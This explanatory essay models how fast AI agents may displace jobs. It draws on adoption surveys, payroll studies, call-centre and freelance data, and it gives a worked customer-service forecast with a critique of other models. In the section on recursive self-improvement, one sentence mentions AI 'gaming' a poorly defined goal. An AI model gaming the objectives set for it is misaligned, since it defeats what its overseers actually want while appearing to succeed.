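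General-purpose models can now read images without a company first training its own system, which can remove much of the fixed cost that ruled out automation at the bakery. The price of a successful result is also falling faster than 20 percent a year. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for Fable 5.2, 20 percent less than for Fable 5.1. The share of freelance projects accepted rose from 17.9 percent with Fable 5.1 to 41.3 percent with Fable 5.2. If both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, an accepted project costs about 65 percent less with Fable 5.2.

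Many firms still can't justify the cost of automation on their own. The later vision study by Li and colleagues put the share of pay worth automating by a single firm at about 11 percent. Its methods differ from the earlier study's, so the lower figure does not mean automation became less attractive.

The same test applies to the freelance projects. A client who tries the agent first pays for every attempt and still pays the freelancer whenever the agent fails. Leaving out the time for checking, this is cheaper only if

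cost of an attempt < success rate × freelancer's price

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount, its 15.8 percent success rate made it worth trying only on projects that cost more than about $950. At a 41.3 percent success rate and the same budget, the threshold drops to about $360. That is below the mean project cost of $633 but above the median of $200, so the client would do better to give the typical project straight to a freelancer. If an attempt cost $50, the threshold would be about $120, and most of the projects would be worth an attempt.

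### How fast reliability is rising

Agents may soon be reliable enough to remove most of the remaining human labor. In about a year, the best agent's pass rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5 percent to about 41 percent, a 27-fold increase in the odds of passing. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the best agent will pass 90 percent of the projects around August 2027 and 99 percent in the spring of 2028. If checking takes a quarter of the original time, the human labor left would fall from 84 hours out of 100 to 26 in about a year and a half.

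AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

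The progress extends well beyond programming. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 judgments of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from across the labor market. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. If that pattern holds, agents should approach an acceptable standard in many occupations at about the same time.

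Part of the rise on the freelance projects, though, came from a better setup for the agents. For its July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized its drafts. Companies can do the same, but only once. The projects that agents still fail may also be harder than the ones they have passed, and if so, the odds of success will grow more slowly.

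METR's evidence of acceleration comes largely from tasks with clear answers, which are also the cheapest to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. An employer deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work has the same difficulty. A few dozen results are not enough to distinguish 98 percent reliability from 99.5 percent, and when a mistake costs 30 times as much as the task, checking every result pays at 98 percent but not at 99.5 percent.

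## What adoption surveys, usage records and payrolls show

If employers have begun to hand work to AI without checking every result, surveys should eventually show firms using it, usage records should show workers giving it whole tasks, and payrolls should grow more slowly or shrink. Economists agree that AI use has spread quickly but disagree about how many jobs it has eliminated.

### How many firms use AI

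Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023. Two years later almost 10 percent did.

In November 2025 the Bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether they used it in any business function, including marketing, bookkeeping and hiring. The rate jumped to about 17 percent. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, calculated that the new wording raised measured use by 159 percent among manufacturers and by 47 percent among professional firms. Many factories had presumably been using AI in the office and answering no to the old question. If a forecaster joins the two series, adoption appears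 to nearly double within weeks.

The new series rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Later that month, the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new wording seems to have confused few respondents.

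Large firms use AI much more than small ones. The rates below are Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October, and the shares of firms and employment come from Allen.

| Employees | Share of all firms | Share of all employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 27% | 21–24% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 8% | 28% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 10% | 34% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56% | 41% |

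In the same survey, AI use averages about 23 percent when every firm counts equally and about 34 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. In May, 39.7 percent of information firms used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Fitting the logistic equation to the rise since November 2025 gives a κ of about 0.5 a year, assuming every firm eventually adopts AI. At that speed, adoption takes nearly nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of firms and reaches half of them around the end of 2028. These estimates cover any use of AI, including by a single employee who drafts newsletters with a chatbot.

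Firms have predicted their own adoption well. Around the turn of the year, 22 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. In July, between 21.5 and 21.8 percent were using it.

### Why other surveys give higher rates

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. Allen reports that an Atlanta Fed survey of American executives found that 78 percent of the labor force worked at such firms. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organizations that used AI, but Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that more than a third of all respondents worked at organizations with revenue above $1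 billion.

Ramp, a company that processes business spending, found that 55.9 percent of the firms in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's data cover only its own customers, who are probably quicker than most firms to buy new software.

| Who is counted | Date | Rate |
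|---|---|---|
| Firms, Census Bureau | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Labor force at firms using language models, Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | 54% |
| Labor force at firms using any AI, Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | 78% |

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the spread is that the surveys sample different populations and count different units. But weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points between the Bureau's 18 percent and the Atlanta Fed's 78, so most of the gap must have other causes. The Census question covers only the last two weeks, and firms may still take it to mean substantial use, as the survey's designers originally intended. Executives may know about uses that the person filling in a Census form does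 not, and they may feel pressure to report using AI.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about generative AI since August 2024. In their November 2025 survey, 41 percent of workers used it for their job, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week.

Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask about hours, which are a better input for capacity arithmetic than the share of workers who use AI. They estimated that in August 2025, when 37 percent of workers used generative AI, workers were using it during 5.7 percent of all working hours and it saved 1.6 percent of total hours. At a company with 1,000 employees, that saving equals the hours of 16 employees, whereas multiplying the headcount by the adoption rate gives 370.

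### Getting help and handing over a task

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists, classifies a large sample of ChatGPT messages sent before the summer of 2025 by what users asked for. Users asked for information or advice in about 49 percent of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40 percent, and did neither in the rest. They asked it to produce something in 56 percent of messages about work, and most of those were writing tasks. About two thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user had supplied.

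Anthropic divides conversations with its model Claude into automation, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and augmentation, in which the two work on it together or the user is learning. In its September 2025 report, automation accounted for 49 percent of conversations in the Claude app and augmentation for 47 percent. By that November augmentation was ahead again, 52 percent to 45. Among companies that build Claude into their own software, 77 percent of use was automation, so the app's nearly even split is a poor guide to business use. It is also a poor guide to ChatGPT use, because Claude's users do much more programming.

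Delegating a task to AI doesn't imply that a worker lost it. In the Census Bureau's supplement of November 2025 to February 2026, 10 percent of the firms using AI said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 percent said it performed a task nobody had been doing, according to Tabarrok. Another 44 percent said it helped employees with work they already did. Sixty-four percent had changed nothing about their business to use AI, so most have not yet made the complementary investments that slowed the adoption of earlier machines.

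Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for stronger evidence of delegation in "skills", files of instructions that programmers write so that an AI agent can do a job repeatedly. They collected about 888,000 skills from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and measured how closely each matched nearly 18,000 tasks in the Labor Department's database of occupations. People had written skills mainly for tasks that AI is technically good at. Chat use was less closely tied to AI's technical ability, because chat takes so little effort that people try it on all kinds of tasks.

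But among occupations that require a master's degree or more, the better-paid ones had fewer matching agents. The better-paid work may be hard to specify in advance, or the people who do it may have enough control over their jobs to decide not to automate them. A forecaster who assumes that employers will automate the most expensive labor first would expect the reverse. The files are seriously limited as evidence because they come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, and a published file doesn't show that anyone uses it at work.

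Actual use covers much less of each occupation than AI could technically handle. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, estimated in early 2026 that language models could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but found significant automated or work-related use in Claude's records for only 33 percent.

### What employers say about jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the latest round, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. These must be percentages of the firms that use AI, because two years earlier 5.4 percent reported an effect when only about 5 percent of all firms used AI. If so, AI had reduced employment at about 0.4 percent of American firms.

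Yotzov and colleagues got similar answers in four countries. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

The few firms that go further in adopting AI report more change. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks from employees, the share saying it had taken over a large number of them rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more functions and spent more on reorganizing around it were more likely to report a fall in employment. Letting workers use AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts after accounting for those two factors. Firms that reorganized may have been planning cuts anyway.

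### Pay records from Denmark and the United States

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations that chatbots should affect strongly, including accountants, journalists, software developers and customer-support staff. They linked the answers to official records and compared how pay and hours changed for workers who used chatbots and those who did not. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

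"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" reports that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 Danish occupations studied, and it rules out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but very little of that gain showed up in their pay. The records end in 2024, before companies had capable agents, and most Danish workers are covered by collective agreements, which may slow changes in pay.

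In the United States, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment by age group and occupational exposure to AI, using monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll processor. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, a figure the economists later revised to 16 percent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall and often grew. Pay changed little.

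Companies that grew too fast in 2021 and then faced higher interest rates might have stopped hiring graduates even without AI. To allow for this, the economists compared exposed and unexposed occupations within the same company in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that hit the whole company equally. The decline remained, even when they left out technology firms. But if many companies had over-hired junior programmers specifically, the later cut in hiring would still show up as an effect of AI.

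Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, examined résumé and job-posting data on 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment at these firms fell by nearly 8 percent relative to other firms within a year and a half, almost entirely because they hired fewer people. Senior employment kept growing. This design has a different weakness, since a firm that recruits AI specialists may be changing its staff for other reasons.

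Follow-up studies in 2026 have not settled the argument. In August, Stanford researchers extended the payroll evidence to June 2026 and again found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs lagged, largely because of weaker hiring. The researchers call their results early and descriptive and don't claim that AI was the cause, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). In June, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but they found signs that young people were having more trouble getting hired in exposed occupations.

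These results are compatible. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs are 2 percent of all workers. A 16 percent fall in their number would lower total employment by about 0.3 percent, or less if some of them found other work, and that change would be too small to see in the national unemployment rate.

### One and a half million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US compared American white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million actual jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million on the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the missing workers were never hired, and they warn that higher interest rates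 and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

The size of the gap depends on the trend and on which jobs are counted. The gap disappears if the researchers' trend grows about two thirds of a percentage point a year too fast after 2019. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, puts the shortfall in finance, information, and professional and business services at roughly 3 million jobs, or 2 million after a generous allowance for error.

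The timing makes AI an unlikely main cause of the early decline. White-collar jobs began to fall in the spring of 2023, when fewer than 4 percent of firms used AI to produce anything. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) makes a similar point. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries with widespread AI use was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole had barely changed.

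### Why hiring falls before layoffs rise

As at AT&T's telephone exchanges, a company can cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. The missing hires are usually junior ones. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees, of whom 15 percent leave each year. It normally hires 150 people to replace them, 50 of them new graduates. AI now saves 2 percent of the work, so the company needs 20 fewer people and takes all 20 from its graduate hiring. Total employment falls by 2 percent, graduate hiring falls by 40 percent, and there are no layoffs. In general,

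fall in junior hiring = s / (t × g)

where s is the share of labor saved, t is the share of staff who leave in a year and g is the share of new hires who are junior. With the 1.6 percent of hours that Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated, junior hiring at this company would fall by about a third.

A small labor saving can therefore have a large effect on young workers, so their employment is a good place to look for displacement. But the formula gives the same result when a company needs 2 percent fewer people because interest rates have risen. A sharp fall in junior hiring is strong evidence that employers want less labor, but only weak evidence that automation is the reason.

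Automation can reduce hours without changing the number of jobs, since an employer may first cut overtime or temporary staff, or let people finish early. Workers can keep the time they save without telling anyone. A company can also end a contract with an outside supplier, so that any layoffs happen at another firm, perhaps in another country.

### Call centers

Forecasters most often expected AI to replace customer support first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said customer support would be "totally gone", as Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

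Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-center employment at 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen from a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any earlier quarter since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-center employment used to move with other office employment, but after ChatGPT came out it stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing.

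People who leave rarely do better. Of those who change jobs, 10.8 percent move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half move to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

In the Philippines, where the industry is one of the largest in the world, the trade association reports that contact centers and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7 percent increase that brought employment to 1.68 million. The association has cut its 2028 target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. The old target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, so the cut may only correct an optimistic plan. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is helping the offshore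 industry expand.

Both figures can be right, since a world total can fall while one country gains work from others. They also cover different periods, and the Philippine count stops before Revelio's steepest quarter. Jamaica's outsourcing industry, by contrast, lost a third of its jobs in two years and now has about 40,000, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The head of the country's industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers. Trade associations have reason to play down AI, because their members sell human labor.

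A study published in 2025 found that AI assistance let support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. If every call center in the world made the same gain and customers had no more problems than before, the industry would need 13 percent fewer people. The 5.3 percent decline is less than half as large. Some centers probably don't use AI yet, and cheaper support may have led companies to offer more of it.

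### Freelancers

Freelancers have no notice period and no contract beyond the current job, so a fall in demand reaches them quickly, but layoff statistics don't count them. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied the freelance site Upwork after ChatGPT's release. Writers and others in the most affected occupations won about 2 percent fewer jobs a month than comparable freelancers, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5 percent.

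*AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) compares a forecast with what freelancers in Nairobi experienced. Latif scored tasks in writing, virtual assistance, transcription and software development by how far AI could replace them or speed them up. The model predicted high disruption, meaning large changes in how people work, in all four occupations. Its scores for vulnerability, meaning the risk to workers' income, were lower and varied by occupation.

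One reason is that freelancers spend much of their time on unpaid work. Suppose a freelancer earns $10 an hour for 30 paid hours a week and spends another 10 hours on unpaid tasks such as looking for jobs, for an average of $7.50 per hour worked. If competition from AI cuts the rate to $8, the average falls to $6. If AI also halves the unpaid work, the freelancer earns $240 for 35 hours, or about $6.86 an hour, which reverses more than half of the drop in the average.

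Latif surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They described new ways of working and stiffer competition, and those who had learned new skills and used AI strategically had different concerns about losing work than the others did. A survey this small can't measure how many people AI has displaced, and it leaves out anyone who had already given up freelancing. It suggests that AI first affected competition and pay, which job counts don't measure.

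### Which forecasts the data can test

The data contradict any forecast that treats computing capacity as labor already replaced. Capacity arithmetic implies that OpenAI's chips alone could do the work of 34 to 50 million people by the end of 2026. The largest estimate of missing American office jobs, from all causes, is 3 million. That estimate excludes jobs abroad, where OpenAI also has customers, but employers in Denmark and the Philippines have not replaced tens of millions of workers either.

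Call centers still have about 95 percent of the jobs they had at their peak, so predictions that AI would quickly eliminate those jobs have also failed so far. The jobs could still disappear over a longer period if the decline keeps getting steeper.

The evidence also gives only weak support to the forecast that AI will have no effect on jobs. The most precise finding of no effect uses data that end in 2024. The Census Bureau's survey answers on employment end in February 2026 and the payroll data in June, but the best agent's pass rate on freelance projects did not reach 41 percent until November. Employers could hardly have reorganized around agents that capable before the data ended.

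Several forecasts have not yet reached their dates. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. Declines of 3 to 8 percent in the share of entry-level postings, or 16 percent in the relative employment of young workers, are in the direction Amodei predicted but far short of half. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted a much smaller effect, a 0.7 percent cut in employment at their firms over three years. Their employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. An effect that small would be hard to separate from ordinary changes in the economy, even after 2029.

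The Census Bureau may provide a better test sooner. It has asked firms about AI's effect on their employment in surveys two years apart, and if it keeps to that interval, it will ask again in the winter of 2027–28.

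## From AI capacity to a dated forecast of displacement

To forecast displacement by a given date, a forecaster can start with capacity arithmetic and correct it. Turning the capacity ceiling into a number of jobs requires estimates of how much of the work AI does well and cheaply enough, how fast employers hand that work over, how much checking and repair this leaves for people, and how much extra work a cheaper service attracts. The forecaster can give a source for each estimate and check each one separately when the date arrives.

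### The corrected sum

The first step is still to compute the ceiling, W, for the year in question. If W is smaller than the amount of work employers want to hand over, it is the forecast. Otherwise it drops out, and

jobs = E × (1 + g × a) × (1 − s × (1 − v) × a)

E is the number of jobs the occupation would have without AI, and s is the share of its hours that AI can do reliably and cheaply enough. The share of those hours that employers have handed over is a, which follows the logistic equation at speed κ. People spend v hours on checking and repair for every hour handed over. Customers want a proportion g more of the service at full adoption.

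Headlines often fail to distinguish s from a. "AI will do half of customer service" could describe what the software can do today or what employers will use it for in 2045. Researchers can measure s now by testing agents, but they have to estimate κ from the record of an earlier technology.

### Customer service representatives

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in the United States in 2024 and expects about 5 percent fewer by 2034. By the estimates given earlier, OpenAI's chips alone could do the work of 34 to 50 million people by the end of 2026, at least twelve times that number. Uncorrected capacity arithmetic would therefore predict that the job disappears now.

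The example sets s at 50 percent. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant handled two thirds of its customer-service chats, but those were probably the shorter ones. In 2025 the company began hiring people for the work again because quality had suffered. Little of the work is ruled out by price, since an hour of work at GPT-5's level costs a few dollars at most and a representative earns about $20 an hour.

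Suppose supervisors review one conversation in five, spending a quarter of the time a person would have needed to handle each one, and 15 percent of conversations go to a person who starts again. For every 100 hours of work handed over, people then spend 5 hours reviewing and 15 hours redoing conversations, so v is 0.2. If customers get in touch 10 percent more often once help is instant, g is 0.1. At full adoption, the occupation would have 1.1 × 0.6, or 66 percent, of the jobs it would have had without AI.

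The starting value of a is 5 percent at the end of 2026. The Census Bureau's survey implies that AI had taken over a task from employees at about 2 percent of firms last winter, and call centers are probably ahead of the average firm.

| Speed of adoption | κ | Jobs lost by end of 2030 | Jobs lost by end of 2035 | A quarter of jobs gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, like computers at work | 0.1 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 2067 |
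| Middling, like the average of 21 past innovations | 0.3 | 130,000 | 390,000 | 2040 |
| Fast, like generative AI at work since ChatGPT | 1.25 | 830,000 | 950,000 | 2030 |

The slow speed comes from Esposito and Zhang's figures for computers at work. AT&T's dial telephones spread at nearly the same rate in the 1930s. Both calculations assume that everyone would eventually adopt. If only 60 percent of workers would ever need a computer, κ is about 0.17, and the last date in the top row moves from 2067 to 2051.

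The fast speed comes from assuming that 1 percent of workers used generative AI for their job when ChatGPT came out, and 45 percent did three and a half years later. This is generous because asking a chatbot a question is much easier than having it serve a customer, and because adoption has already slowed. In the year to November 2025, adoption spread at a κ of about 0.44, and at that speed a quarter of the jobs would be gone in 2036.

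The next table changes one input to the middle case at a time and shows when a quarter of the jobs would be gone.

| Input | Values tried | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption, κ | 0.1 to 1.25 | 2067 to 2030 |
| Share of hours AI can do, s | 40% to 67% | 2053 to 2037 |
| Share already handed over | 2% to 17% | 2043 to 2036 |
| Extra demand, g | 20% to none | 2044 to 2038 |
| Checking and repair, v | 0.3 to 0.1 | 2043 to 2039 |
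| Computing capacity, W | a tenth to ten times as much | no change |

The 17 percent is what a would have to be if AI had caused the entire 5.3 percent fall in the world's call-center employment.

The speed of adoption moves the date by 37 years, more than twice as much as any other input. The share of hours AI can do has a different kind of importance, because below about 40 percent the occupation never loses a quarter of its jobs, at any speed. Computing capacity, which capacity arithmetic measures most carefully, doesn't matter here at all. (It could matter if every other occupation wanted the same chips at once.)

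The forecast for the end of 2030 is therefore a loss of 60,000 to 830,000 jobs, which is too wide a range to plan with. One more year of data would narrow it, because the occupation loses about 90,000 jobs during 2027 on the fast path and about 14,000 on the middling path. World call-center employment has been falling by about 2 percent a year. The same rate in the United States would mean a loss of about 55,000 jobs a year, which is between the two paths.

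Even the fast path need not bring many layoffs. Losses peak in 2029 at about 300,000 jobs a year, while the Bureau expects roughly 340,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. Employers could make these cuts by leaving almost all of those openings unfilled.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument for a low κ in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting those products, and argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, organizations and institutions can change. They expect large economic effects to take decades. They distrust comparisons showing generative AI spreading faster than the personal computer, because these count even light users.

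They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. In the formula, this corresponds to a high v, which stays high partly by choice. A high v slows displacement less than a low κ does, but its effect doesn't fade with time.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also forecasts a late date, but for different reasons. In a November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, he gave 2040 as his median for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Even so, he expects that within a year AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

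Erdil doubts what he calls the software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI research so much that a fixed stock of chips yields perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a related economic argument in a 2025 interview, transcribed in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They said the Industrial Revolution needed more than horsepower, because farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed together, and they expect very capable AI to be one change among many in the same way.

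Full automation means automating every job, including plumbing and surgery. A forecaster can accept Erdil's 2040 date for it and still expect customer service jobs, which are done mostly by phone and text, to decline much sooner.

### The case for a few years

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to agree that wide automation was far off, but he attributed this to what AI could not yet do rather than to slow adoption. "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities," he wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He argued that every job requires skills and context that differ between people and from day to day, so a lab cannot train an AI in all of them beforehand. He also argued that an AI that learned on the job as people do would spread very quickly, because it would be easier to bring into a company than a new employee. In terms of the formula, he thought that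 s was low and that κ would jump once s was high.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away.

Part of Patel's evidence is METR's finding about the pace of research at Anthropic. He also cites Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. He adds that over the summer, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. The rest of his evidence comes from mathematics, where in two years AI went from barely solving high-school competition problems to solving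 a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, since a lab can measure whether a change made training more efficient without needing to understand why.

A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody must first define the measure, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into one that AI can pursue without gaming it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that some measures are already good, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In his study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers produce without expertise in other fields. He concedes that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything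 and could not do his video editor's job.

Faster research would raise s and lower v. But even if perfect agents arrived tomorrow, with s at 100 percent and no checking needed, customer service would not lose a quarter of its jobs until 2033 at the middle speed of adoption. With today's imperfect agents and the fast speed, it would reach that point in 2030. For this occupation, then, Patel's new timeline matters less than his older claim that good enough AI spreads quickly.

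κ may also rise because agents can write the software that connects them to a company's records and learn its procedures from old transcripts. If each adopter makes the next one's job easier, so that κ starts at 0.3 and rises toward 1.5 as in the earlier example, the middling date moves from 2040 to 2033. Such a rise is plausible for the technical work, but an agent can't yet settle who is responsible when it promises a customer the wrong refund.

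New firms have nothing to reorganize and can build customer support around AI agents from the start, but the growth of earlier new firms suggests that this route is slow by itself. Firms founded after 1978 had 42 percent of American payroll jobs twenty years later. If only new firms adopted agents, and they grew at that pace, customer service would have about 13 percent fewer jobs by 2046. New firms speed up displacement mainly by pushing older firms to copy them, or by growing much faster than earlier new firms did.

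### A model without adoption costs

Epoch AI has built a model that extends capacity arithmetic to the whole economy. Its announcement, *GATE* (2025), reports that even under conservative assumptions the world could build enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth during that period would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year. Erdil, who started the project, expects much slower change than the model's default settings produce.

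The model calculates the number of digital workers for each task by dividing the computing power given to the task by the computing power needed to match one person. This is the usual capacity calculation with a separate h for each task. According to Epoch AI's documentation, matching one person for a year takes 10¹⁵ operations on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. The 10²⁸ operations a year that the model starts with would supply 10 trillion workers for the easiest task or 10,000 for the hardest, assuming AI had already learned to do both.

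In the model, the tasks AI can do depend on how much computing power has gone into training. By default, automating every task takes 10^36.5 operations, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The documentation assumes that training computation grows by about five factors of ten a decade, so the range of eight factors of ten covers about 16 years. Epoch AI lists the training requirement among the inputs that matter most.

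Building chips quickly is expensive in the model. With its default settings, doubling the stock of chips in a year costs ten times what the same chips would cost at a gentle pace. The penalty for adding ordinary capital quickly is milder. But *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, includes no cost or delay for companies installing AI. A task counts as automated when enough computing power exists, and an imaginary planner seeking the best outcome for the average household immediately puts that power to use. By default, displaced workers move to other tasks without friction.

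In the formula above, the model supplies W and s for each year and sets a to 1. Setting a to 1 for customer service would remove a third of the jobs at once. This assumption also helps explain some odd early results. The default run gives world growth of 23 percent in 2027, as Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out, and immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI.

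Epoch AI warns against reading the results as precise predictions and offers three optional assumptions that slow growth: investors doubt that full automation is possible, the benefits of research leak to competitors, and workers cannot change tasks at all. With all three applied, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. None of the three slows a company's adoption of AI that already works.

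Weak links are also less limiting in the model than in Jones and Tonetti's work, because its default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice theirs. If AI labor were unlimited on a third of tasks and people stayed on their current tasks, the economy's total labor input would rise by 87 percent with the model's elasticity and by 19 percent with Jones and Tonetti's.

### An adoption curve chosen in advance

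Some forecasts do include an adoption curve, and then everything depends on where it comes from. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, score 236 American occupations in five metropolitan areas. The score for an occupation is

score = sum over tasks of (importance × AI capability × workflow coverage) × adoption

Coverage is how fully an agent can finish a task without human help, and adoption follows a logistic curve for the region. A score of 0.35 means moderate risk and 0.65 means high risk. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 70.8 percent of the occupations pass 0.35 by 2027 and 93.2 percent by 2030.

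Capability and coverage stay fixed, so only adoption changes from year to year. Credit analysts, who have the highest score, go from 0.31 in 2025 to 0.43 in 2027 and 0.47 in 2030. Dividing each score by that year's adoption rate gives about 0.515, so no occupation could reach the high-risk threshold even with universal adoption. A forecast built this way can't show the effect of better AI, which has improved greatly since the benchmarks used in the forecast.

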